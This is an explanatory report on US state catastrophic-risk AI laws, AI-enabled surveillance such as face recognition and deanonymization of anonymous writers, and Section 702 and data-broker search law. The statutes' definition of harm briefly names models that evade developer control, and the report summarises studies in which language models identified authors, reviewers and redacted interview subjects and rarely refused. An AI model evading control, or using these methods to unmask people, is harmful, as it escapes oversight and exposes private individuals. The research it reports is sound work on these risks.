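# Surveillance and Job Loss in AI Policy: The Proposals Alongside Catastrophic-Risk Law

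## What catastrophic-risk laws cover and what they leave out

AI policy consists of the laws, regulations and public programmes that governments use to try to shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. In the United States, much of it comes from the states. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 of them, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer for legislators from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. The press calls all of these bills "AI legislation", though they cover subjects as different as faked videos, biased decision-making software and AI systems that escape human control.

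Catastrophic-risk laws are a small group within that total. They require developers of the most capable AI models to plan for, test for or report risks of mass casualties or very large damage. Legislators also face calls to address two more everyday harms. One is AI-enabled surveillance, the use of AI to identify, track, profile or search for people in data about them. The other is displacement, the loss of work to machines. The catastrophic-risk laws enacted so far cover neither, partly because of how they define harm and partly because of whom they regulate.

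### The three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a catastrophic-risk law, and the three texts share most of their wording. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed its successor, SB 53, in September 2025, according to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and Illinois with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. At the Illinois signing, Governor JB Pritzker complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass anything similar, the Daily Herald reported.

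All three laws apply to "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or has started to. A *large* frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. The million-dollar penalties and most of the duties fall on large developers.

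The central duty is to publish a safety plan, or "frontier AI framework". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislative archive AGORA's copy of SB 53, lists ten topics that the plan must address, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerously capable, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it prevents theft of the model's weights (the numbers learned in training, which a thief could use to run the model). The state lets each company set its own danger thresholds, but the company must follow the plan it published, and the attorney general can sue if it does not. If the company changes the plan, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

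Besides the plan, SB 53 requires any developer that releases a new frontier model to publish a report on it. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments in that report, and must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. Every frontier developer must report "critical safety incidents", such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model or by theft of its weights. The law also protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation when they report a danger.

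New York's version, the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, shortens the deadline for incident reports and requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they operate a frontier model in the state. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must see unredacted documents and have no financial interest in the company, which then publishes a redacted copy of the audit report. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that neither California nor New York requires an audit.

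| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
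| Filing before operating in the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The state has also opened registration for large developers.

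### A weapon, a search and a call centre

The three laws define catastrophic risk the same way. To meet the definition, a model must contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

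Suppose someone uses a frontier model to work out how to grow and release a pathogen, and 200 people fall seriously ill. This meets both tests. Before the attack, a large developer should have assessed whether its model could give such help, applied the safeguards in its own plan and published a summary. After the attack, it has 15 days to report in California, or 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The statutes penalize a failure in any of those steps. A developer that did everything in its plan and still contributed to the attack owes nothing under them, although they do not stop victims from suing under other law.

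Suppose a police officer uses AI software to search a database of phone locations and pick out everyone who attended a certain meeting. Nobody dies and no property is damaged. The software did none of the three listed things, and a human directed the search. The software may well not be a frontier model, since matching locations to names takes far less than 10^26 operations of training. The definition also excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government", which is a further obstacle if the officer works for a federal agency.

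Job losses at a firm that replaces its call centre with an AI system also fail the tests, but for different reasons. Separate decisions by many employers are not a single incident, and a model that answers calls as its owner wants has not attacked anyone or evaded control. This would be true even if enough companies did the same for lost wages to exceed $1 billion, and a lawyer argued that wages are a kind of property, which the statutes define only as "tangible or intangible property". The statutes also provide that a fall in the value of equity does not count as damage, so the collapse of an outsourcing company's shares would not qualify either.

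SB 53 does give organised labour a small role elsewhere. It sets up a 14-member body to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute, and reserves three seats for unions or similar groups whose members are affected by AI, but the body has no authority over layoffs.

### Why these harms need a different kind of law

These omissions are deliberate. The California legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to track serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. A law built for that purpose is poorly suited to surveillance and job loss. The institute's primer helps explain the mismatch. It sorts AI legislation by the harm it addresses (the "why"), the considerations that should shape it (the "how") and the actor it binds (the "where").

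The institute lists six kinds of harm: misinformation, bias in automated decisions, loss of privacy and surveillance, economic harm from automation, security threats, and psychological harm. It puts SB 53 and the RAISE Act under security threats, separate from surveillance and job loss. It thinks privacy may be easier to address than other AI risks because states have spent years building data-protection law that they can adapt. It is less optimistic about job loss and considers comprehensive legislation unlikely in the near future. AI advances so unevenly that legislators cannot easily tell which occupations it will replace first. The categories overlap, since an employer's monitoring software can invade workers' privacy and also supply the data for automating their jobs.

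Of the institute's seven considerations for how to address a harm, the most relevant here is whether to prevent it or respond to it afterwards. Catastrophic-risk laws lean towards prevention because nobody can undo a mass poisoning. Prevention matters for surveillance for a different reason. A search of a million people's movements takes a little privacy from each of them, often without their knowledge, and the institute notes that rules that work only after the fact poorly protect people whose individual losses are too small to justify a lawsuit. Losing a job is a large loss for the worker, but the dismissals come from thousands of employers over months or years, and AI is seldom the only cause. A court could rarely determine whose model caused a dismissal. Public programmes that pay regardless of cause avoid that problem, which is one reason so many proposals on job loss involve benefits,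 taxes and retraining. The institute's last consideration is whether regulation is the right tool, and the answer is less obvious for job loss than for weapons.

The cases also differ in intention. No developer wants its model to help a poisoner, so a duty to test for that outcome pushes the company towards something it already wants. A police department buys search software in order to search, and a company buys an automated call centre in order to pay fewer people. When these systems work as intended, safety tests would find no fault and there would be no incident to report. The legislature has to decide whether the purpose is acceptable and on what conditions, weighing benefits such as solved crimes and cheaper services. The institute argues that the worst case for automation may also be the best one, since AI able to do most jobs could also bring enormous growth if the gains reached everyone.

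Much AI-related surveillance and job replacement is also legal. By contrast, making a biological weapon is already a crime, and catastrophic-risk law only adds a duty for AI developers. In the United States, an employer can generally dismiss staff because a machine is cheaper, subject to any contract and to rules on advance notice. Whether an agency may search or buy personal data without a judge's permission depends on the kind of data and whose it is. Because SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity, it does not cover a federal agency's lawful searches, and anyone who wants to restrict them has to change the law on searches.

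The institute divides the AI industry into seven kinds of actor: chip makers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, deployers, enabling platforms (such as online marketplaces) and end users. A *developer* trains the model, and a *deployer*, such as a hospital, police force or employer, uses it in a product or service. According to MultiState, SB 53 was unusual because it addressed developers, since earlier AI bills had mostly addressed the businesses that use AI.

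The institute's general rule is that controls early in this chain, on chips, cloud computing and data, suit harms that are recognisable without context, while later controls, on parties from model developers to platforms, suit harms that depend on context. Of the later controls, it finds that rules on deployers give lawmakers the most context. The harms of surveillance and job loss depend almost entirely on context. A model that can sort location records can do so for a search-and-rescue team, for a detective with a judge's permission or for a detective without it. The company that trained the model usually cannot tell which, but the police department can. Under a principle of tort law for such cases, responsibility should go to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, which here is normally the police chief or the employer.

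Catastrophic-risk laws cover a short list of rich companies, which one office can watch. Rules on surveillance or layoffs have to bind deployers, such as thousands of police departments or millions of employers, and the institute warns that direct regulation may be impractical where an industry is so fragmented. Surveillance law could also target data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal data, since there are fewer of them than police departments. Developers can also write limits on surveillance into their contracts, and the institute cites the dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Pentagon as a recent flashpoint over such limits.

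### How a bill becomes law, and what can override it

Most of the proposals on surveillance and job loss are not yet law. A bill in Congress is *introduced* when a member of the House or the Senate files its text, which then receives a number and goes to a committee. One sponsor is enough, so introduction is no sign of wider support. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development* that dozens of AI bills had been introduced by September 2026. A committee can hold hearings, amend the text and send it to the full chamber, but most bills never leave committee. Those that do must pass both chambers in identical words, and the Senate usually needs 60 of its 100 votes to end debate. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. Any bill unfinished when a two-year Congress ends lapses, and the present Congress ends in January 2027.

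A *discussion draft* is at an even earlier stage. Legislators circulate it for comment before introducing it as a bill, and no committee can vote on it until they introduce it.

State bills follow much the same path, with the governor in the president's place. Companies often bargain over bills in committee. TechNet, a trade association, for example, opposed SB 53 unless its author amended it, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The text may still change after the governor signs. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December after negotiating changes, which became law only on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so "passed", "enacted" and "in force" can refer to three dates spread over a year and a half.

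Because the US Constitution makes federal law supreme, Congress can expressly override, or *preempt*, state law on a subject. A state rule also gives way when nobody could obey both it and a federal one. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it overrides any rule that a Californian city or county has adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

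## How AI lowers the cost of watching people

Surveillance involves collecting data, working out whom the data describe, linking records from different places, searching them, inferring what they don't state outright, and acting on the result. Most of these tasks used to take hours of staff time, so governments and companies could watch only a few people closely. AI now does much of the work in minutes, for a few dollars. It also makes mistakes at each stage, and an early mistake can lead to an arrest.

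### Collecting data

Police once had to watch suspects one at a time, by following them or tapping their phones. After 11 September 2001, American agencies moved towards mass collection of phone and internet records. Cindy Cohn and Bruce Schneier argue in *25 Years of Mass Surveillance is Enough* (2026) that law enforcement now uses such methods routinely. Phones, shops and licence plate readers produce much of the data without a detective's involvement, and agencies can buy or borrow the rest. Nazzaro reported in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* that Immigration and Customs Enforcement receives taxpayer data, Medicaid records and travellers' details from other federal agencies. Customs and Border Protection has bought data from the online advertising industry.

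AI affects data collection mainly by giving agencies a reason to collect more. Oliver Stephenson, an AI policy analyst, told Nazzaro that surveillance used to be limited by collection and is now limited by analysis. Millions of location points are worth keeping once software can sort them. The errors at this stage are ordinary, such as a visa photo filed under the wrong name, but they carry over into every later search.

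### Identifying a face

Detectives used to identify a thief from a photograph by showing it to colleagues and witnesses. Face recognition software compares the photograph with a *gallery* of stored faces, which may include mugshots, driving licence photos or pictures from the web. Clearview, whose software many US police forces use, claims to have more than 70 billion images.

Engineers build such software by training a neural network on many photos to give two pictures of the same person a high similarity score and pictures of different people a low one. The operator then sets a cutoff, and the software reports a match for any score above it. A higher cutoff produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's Rekognition software at its default cutoff of 80%, and it matched 28 members of Congress to other people's mugshots. Amazon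 replied that its documentation recommended 99% for police work.

The best evidence on accuracy comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs companies' algorithms on photo collections the companies cannot see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* summarises the results. In a search of 1.6 million mugshots, the best algorithm missed the right person about once in 2,000 searches, at a cutoff that wrongly matched about one in 300 people who were not in the collection. The error rate on this task fell fivefold between 2020 and 2025. Errors are much more common with worse photos. When NIST compared kiosk photos with visa pictures, the best mugshot algorithm missed about one person in 30, compared with one in 500 when both photos were mugshots.

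Accuracy also varies between groups of people. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* measures false matches by comparing good portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. The top algorithm in March 2025 falsely matched West African women over 65 about once in 50 comparisons, and Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 about once in 15,000, according to the federation. Across the ten best algorithms, false matches were on average 23 times more common for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times more common for women than for men. Poor lighting of dark skin causes some missed matches, but false match rates differ between groups even in excellent photos. NIST suggests that one cause is that the training images include too few people from some groups.

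These ratios are uncertain because small groups give noisy estimates, countries use different cameras, and a mislabelled passport photo can look like a false match. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the federation that the gap between racial groups in practice is about 1.5-fold, and Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports very small gaps among the top-ranked algorithms in the latest tests. More fundamentally, NIST compares groups using passport-style and airport photos. Nobody has a large, labelled collection of blurry street footage, so nobody knows the error rates for the pictures police often have.

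### Rare targets and false alerts

Most of a very accurate system's alerts can be false if the people it is looking for are rare. Suppose cameras scan 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are wanted, and the software recognises 90 of the 100 but also wrongly matches one innocent person in 1,000 to somebody on the wanted list. The 999,900 innocent people then set off about 1,000 false alerts. Police receive about 1,090 alerts, of which 90, or about 8%, are right.

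In general, the share of alerts that are right is *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of scanned people who are wanted, *h* is the share of wanted people whom the software recognises, and *f* is the false match rate. With *p* at 0.0001 and *h* at 0.9, the false match rate makes an enormous difference:

| False match rate | False alerts | Correct alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
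|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 300 | 3,333 | 90 | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 90 | 90% |

NIST's mugshot test uses a false match rate of roughly 1 in 300. Police can choose a stricter cutoff, but they will then recognise fewer than 90 of the wanted people. A smaller share of alerts is also correct when fewer wanted people are in the crowd. If there were 10 and the system recognised nine, fewer than 1% of alerts would be correct at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

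Uneven error rates concentrate false alerts on particular groups. In a crowd of one million, if the false-alert rate is 1 in 1,000 for a tenth of the people and 1 in 10,000 for the rest, that tenth accounts for about 100 of the 190 false alerts.

Whether 8% is good enough depends on what the police do next. Asking twelve people for identification to find one murderer may be reasonable, but arresting all twelve would not be.

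### Naming anonymous writers

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also identify people from their writing. Skilled investigators could already do this, but it took them hours, so they reserved it for important targets.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested an *agent*, a language model that can search the web by itself. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and asked the agent who the users were. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly and gave no name for the rest, at a cost of $1 to $4 per user. In a larger test, a pipeline of models tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts on the forum, choosing from about 89,000 candidates. When tuned so that 99% of its answers were right, it matched 45% of the profiles, against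 0.1% for an older statistical method. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who openly link their accounts are probably easier to find than people who are hiding, so the share found would probably be lower among people who are hiding.

Rare targets are a problem here too, but less of one when a model can leave a case unanswered. Using Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues calculated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a true match, their method could find about 9% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it reported would be correct.

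The newest experiment, in *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 1 December 2026), gave models much less help. Each model had to name the author of a single text, with no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. The largest test used 15,136 peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, which had never made public the reviews or who wrote each one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them. In a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving it the conference's published list of reviewers raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%. It also identified the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments, compared with 17% for a model released less than two months earlier.

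The risk falls mostly on people who publish a lot. On Reddit, Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 2% for users who had not posted in the same forum in the past year to 69% for those with more than 500 posts there. Claude Opus 5.5 identified none of the 91 stories by authors it did not know. A whistleblower who has written little online is probably safe from this method, though perhaps not from an agent that can search the web.

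Most of the answers about Reddit were wrong, and a wrong answer can point to a real person, so an investigator who ignored the model's confidence score would accuse many of the wrong people. The score is a useful filter. Across the recent public texts, 87% of Fable 5.2's answers were right when it put its confidence at 25% or more.

Defences against these methods are weak. When Desai and colleagues had another model rewrite Reddit comments to disguise their authors, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 17% to 10%. The models refused fewer than 2% of requests.

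AI can often identify the subject of a document even after names are removed. To test this with known answers, Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 mock interviews from public facts about real people and redacted the direct identifiers. The best systems identified 47–48% of the subjects. When the six strongest systems with web search were highly confident, 89–97% of their answers were right. Wen and Li then masked all named entities in a sample of interviews whose subjects the models had identified. At least one model still identified the subject in 85% of them. The subjects had all publicised themselves on Reddit, so the figures probably overstate the risk to more private people.

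### Linking records

To combine two sets of records, an agency used to need a shared key, such as a social security number, or a clerk to compare the files. AI agents can work from much weaker clues. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated a well-known attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. In the test with the least data about each person, agents re-identified 79% of people, compared with 56% for a classical matching method. In a separate benchmark, agents sometimes linked records to individuals without being asked to identify anyone.

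An agent can also build a profile of someone from little more than a name. The agent in *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) typically started with a person's full name and affiliation, then assembled a profile from public pages. Each profile took less than 10 minutes and cost less than $3, and more than 90% of the facts the agent found were accurate. A long profile could still contain several false statements. An agent may also merge two people who share a name, and a reader who sees only the finished profile might never notice.

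### Searching in plain language

An analyst searching a million messages used to choose keywords, write a database query and read the results. A language model can now take a question in ordinary English, such as "who is planning to attend Saturday's march?", and read all the messages at little cost. In one of Desai and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol judged whether documents averaging about 750 words were written by AI, at a cost of $27 per 1,000 documents. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read 1,000 of them.

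A keyword search misses people who use other words, but anyone can see why it returned a message. It is harder to check why a language model picked one. A vague question such as "who is hostile to the police?" also leaves the model to interpret "hostile", and it may include people who were joking or quoting someone else.

### Inferring traits

Some of the most sensitive facts about a person appear in no record. An investigator could always guess at them by reading someone's letters, but a model can make such guesses about everyone who posts online. Chen and colleagues give the example of a blogger who complains about waiting for a hook turn, a manoeuvre common in Melbourne, and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. From these details, a model can infer the blogger's city and approximate age.

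In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) built a system that infers traits such as age, income and occupation from people's posts. It was right 86.7% of the time on one benchmark and 84.6% on another, so about one guess in seven was wrong. The danger is that a database might store a guess about someone's income beside their date of birth, as though both were facts. But the system cites evidence for more than 98% of its guesses, so a reviewer could check those guesses.

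### Acting on the result

Police departments' policies commonly warn officers that a face recognition match is only a lead and does not justify an arrest, but officers do not always follow them. As of June 2026, 15 people were known to have been wrongfully arrested after a false match, all in the United States, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026).

*More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, by Yu and Wessler, describes the case of Kimberlee Williams, in which several people made errors. After someone impersonated customers at bank branches in Maryland and withdrew thousands of dollars, an investigator for the bank sent a picture of the suspect to an email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through face recognition software and sent back Williams's name. Detectives in three counties compared the photos, thought they looked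 alike and obtained warrants. Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

Face recognition software looks for similar faces, so the people it wrongly picks out often resemble the suspect, which makes its mistakes hard for humans to catch. At least seven of the arrests followed photo line-ups in which the software's match appeared beside people who looked less like the suspect. Police have also overlooked evidence in favour of the people they arrested. Officers in Florida arrested Robert Dillon over an incident more than 300 miles from his home, although a search of licence plate readers had found no record of his car near the scene. They did not tell the court about that search, according to the ACLU, which represents him.

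The 15 cases are not enough to calculate an error rate. They are a minimum, because police have not always told defendants that they used face recognition, according to the AI Incident Database's summary of a *Washington Post* investigation. Nobody has a full count of searches or of the resulting arrests. New York police alone made 2,878 arrests from face recognition in their first five years of using it, according to the federation. Most of the people wrongly arrested are Black, which is consistent with NIST's findings but may also reflect whom police search for and whose mugshots are in the galleries.

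ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Kentucky ruled in November 2026 that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling allows Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested for cheque fraud, to continue his lawsuit against the detective. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that Angela Lipps, who spent about six months in jail after a false facial recognition match, is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million.

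Companies can act on a face recognition match without a judge's approval. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to look for shoplifters, and false matches led its staff to confront customers and search an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators later banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

Face recognition has also helped police. The federation reports that London's Metropolitan Police credit face recognition on fixed cameras with 100 arrests, including that of a kidnapping suspect, and that police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children. These figures show that the software produces useful leads, but not how many of these people the police would have found anyway or how many of the arrests led to convictions.

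### Effects on crime, speech and protest

People may behave differently when they think someone is watching. Most research on this concerns ordinary cameras and internet monitoring rather than AI. *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (Piza, Welsh, Farrington and colleagues, 2019) combined 76 evaluations of security cameras from four decades. Crime fell by about 13% in areas with cameras compared with similar areas without them. The effect was largest in car parks and not significant for violent crime. Cameras that staff actively watched worked better than those that only recorded. This suggests AI monitoring might increase the effect, but the review did not test it.

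In *Police Facial Recognition Applications and Violent Crime Control in U.S. Cities* (2024), Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues used data on 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 and found that violent felonies and homicides fell more where police had adopted face recognition. However, cities chose when to adopt it and may have changed their policing in other ways at the same time.

Fear of surveillance can also discourage people from doing legal things. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) tracked views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. Views fell by nearly 30% after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency. Because reading Wikipedia is legal, the drop is fairly direct evidence of this effect, although page views don't show who stopped reading or why. *Under Surveillance* (Stoycheff, 2016), a survey experiment, reminded some participants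 that the government might monitor what they do online. Among people who considered such monitoring justified, the reminder made those with minority opinions less willing to express them. The experiment measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do.

The strongest evidence on AI and protest comes from China. *AI-tocracy*, by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman (2023), compared local governments' purchases of face recognition software with reports of unrest in the same places. Local police bought more of the software after unrest. To test whether it worked, the economists used the fact that people protest more in good weather. They found that good weather increased protests less in places that had already bought more of the software. The companies that won the contracts then developed more new software, including for commercial customers, so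 repression and innovation supported each other.

Using the weather makes it less likely that the result is explained by calmer places buying the software. The protest counts come from news reports, though, which Chinese censors can suppress. The data also cannot show whether people stayed at home because the police had detained the organisers or because they feared cameras would recognise them.

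## Warrants for searching data the government already holds or buys

American law restricts how the government obtains information more tightly than how it uses that information. This matters more now that AI can go through everything an agency holds. Congress is debating searches of data that agencies already hold and purchases of data from companies, both of which rarely require a judge's permission.

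### From house searches to phone records

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. Police normally need a warrant, which a judge grants on probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. Courts mostly ask whether officers obtained the evidence lawfully, and if they did, officers can usually look at it again without another warrant. Phones are an exception. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court held that police who lawfully take a phone from someone they arrest still need a warrant to search it.

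The Fourth Amendment protects people much less when a company holds their records. In the 1970s, the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution does not protect the privacy of customers' bank records or the phone numbers they dial, because they have already shared that information with a business. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine.

The Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's location records from his phone company, using a court order that required less than probable cause. The justices ruled five to four that this was a search and required a warrant. The majority stressed the "depth, breadth, and comprehensive reach" of the records and that phones create them automatically. But the ruling was narrow. It concerned records that the government had forced a company to hand over,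 and the majority declined to consider foreign affairs or national security.

### An email to a cousin abroad

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, after revelations that the government had spied on civil rights activists, anti-war protesters and political opponents, according to congressional testimony by Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center for Justice. The act set up a secret court to approve surveillance inside the United States, one target at a time. By the 2000s, many foreigners were using American email services, so agencies might need a court order to read messages between two people who had never visited the country. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, removed that requirement for foreigners abroad.

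*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* (2026), a note in the *Texas Law Review*, describes each step of the process. Suppose Maria, an American citizen in Ohio, emails a cousin in Beirut who works for a government ministry, and an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA) thinks the cousin's messages may contain foreign intelligence. The analyst must reasonably believe that the cousin is abroad and not American, but may presume he is foreign if unable to confirm his nationality. The FBI checks this judgement and then compels the cousin's email provider, an American company, to hand over his messages. The court reviews only the agencies' general procedures for choosing targets and handling data, not his individual case.

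Maria's emails are in her cousin's account, so the provider hands them over too. Four appeals courts have found this "incidental" collection constitutional. The FBI can pass the raw messages to the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center. In reports, staff generally replace Americans' names with generic terms. They must delete irrelevant information about Americans when they find it, but a message that nobody has reviewed stays in the database.

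Two years later, an FBI agent receives a tip about Maria and types her email address into the search tool. The agencies call this a "U.S. person query", and critics call it a "backdoor search", according to the Brennan Center's *GOP Leadership Proposal Would Preserve Warrantless Access to Americans’ Private Communications*. The agent needs a foreign intelligence purpose, search terms that are not too broad and a written justification, but no warrant. The agent would need a warrant to get the same emails from Maria's provider for a criminal case.

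FBI staff broke the rules in more than 278,000 of these searches between 2020 and early 2022, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The people they searched for included Black Lives Matter protesters, participants in the attack on the Capitol, donors to a congressional campaign, journalists and crime victims. Congress and the court have since tightened the FBI's rules.

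### Location data for sale

The agent could also find out where Maria goes. Suppose a weather app on her phone records her position every few minutes and passes it to an advertising company, which sells it to a data broker. The broker's file has no names, only a code for each phone. But one phone is at Maria's address at night and at her office during the day, so anyone with the file can tell it is hers.

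To get months of these movements from Maria's phone company, the agent would need a warrant under *Carpenter*, but a broker can sell them to the agent. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 generally stops phone and email companies from voluntarily giving the government customers' records, but most brokers are neither. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data it buys. It reasoned that the government forces nobody when it pays a willing seller, and that private buyers can get the same data. The counterargument is that the records reveal as much about Maria as the ones in *Carpenter* revealed, and that she had as little real choice about creating them.

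Immigration and border agencies have spent tens of millions of dollars on commercial surveillance, according to Reader Supported News' *US Lawmakers Move to Kill the FBI's Warrantless Wiretap Access*. Recent deals include a $22.8 million contract for the Thomson Reuters database CLEAR and real-time phone tracking through brokers such as Pen-Link. The privacy group EPIC warns in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* that agencies could use AI to turn such purchases into mass surveillance. Bulk commercial data was also an issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

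### When a prompt counts as a query

The rules for searching Section 702 data apply only to a "query", which the agencies' procedures define as using "one or more terms to retrieve" information. That definition fits an agent typing an email address better than it fits an analyst asking a language model to summarise or rank everything in the database.

Newer search software matches documents by meaning instead of by keyword. It uses a language model to convert each document and the analyst's question into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that represent their meaning. It then returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's, even if they share no words with it. The government keeps the details of its tools secret, but the Texas note infers that the NSA and CIA have adopted something similar.

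The surveillance court has ruled on such tools twice. In 2023, it let the NSA exclude "processing" from its definition of a query, which includes any action by a machine to identify, label or organise messages. The exclusion ends when the software shows information to a person or makes "affirmative use" of it, for instance in an investigation. The court reasoned that sorting data does little harm to privacy until a person or an algorithm inspects or uses the result. One of its examples was software putting an American on a no-fly list without human involvement.

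In 2024, the court approved a CIA tool that analyses Section 702 data as it arrives. The tool returns results only when an analyst submits a query that follows the usual rules.

Under these rulings, a model does not make a query when it labels every incoming message "finance" or "weapons", but it probably does when it gives an analyst a summary or a ranked list, because that shows information to a person. A query needs a factual justification beforehand. The Texas note argues that current AI probably cannot provide one without first looking at the data, so a human must start each search.

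One weakness is that labelling can involve judgements about people. Suppose a model tags Maria's email "possible extremist" on arrival, and an analyst later asks for all messages with that tag. The analyst has to justify the query, but nobody had to justify the tag that determined whose messages the analyst would read.

Patel (2026) argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that language models are eroding the rules that protect Americans. In Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution*, former officials who consider Section 702 indispensable also urge Congress to ask how agencies use AI with it. Anthropic told the Pentagon that the NSA could use its models on classified material collected under FISA, according to a press report quoted in Restore the Fourth's *Why Bother Querying FISA Databases When You Can Prompt Instead*. The campaign group points out that this material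 must include the Section 702 database.

### Courts disagree about searches by name

The main case on searching Section 702 data for Americans' communications is *United States v. Hasbajrami*. The FBI arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn resident, on terrorism charges in 2011, and he learned only after pleading guilty that the government had used Section 702 data. In 2019, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that searching the database is a separate Fourth Amendment event and so must be reasonable in its own right. It compared the searches to those in *Riley*, where lawful possession of a phone did not justify reading its contents. It also worried that agencies could search such a large store of messages long after collecting them.

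The appeals court sent the case back to a trial judge, who ruled in an opinion unsealed in January 2025 that searching for an American's messages generally requires a warrant. Hasbajrami still lost because the judge found that the agents had relied in good faith on the rules in force at the time. The ruling does not bind other courts because it came from a trial court.

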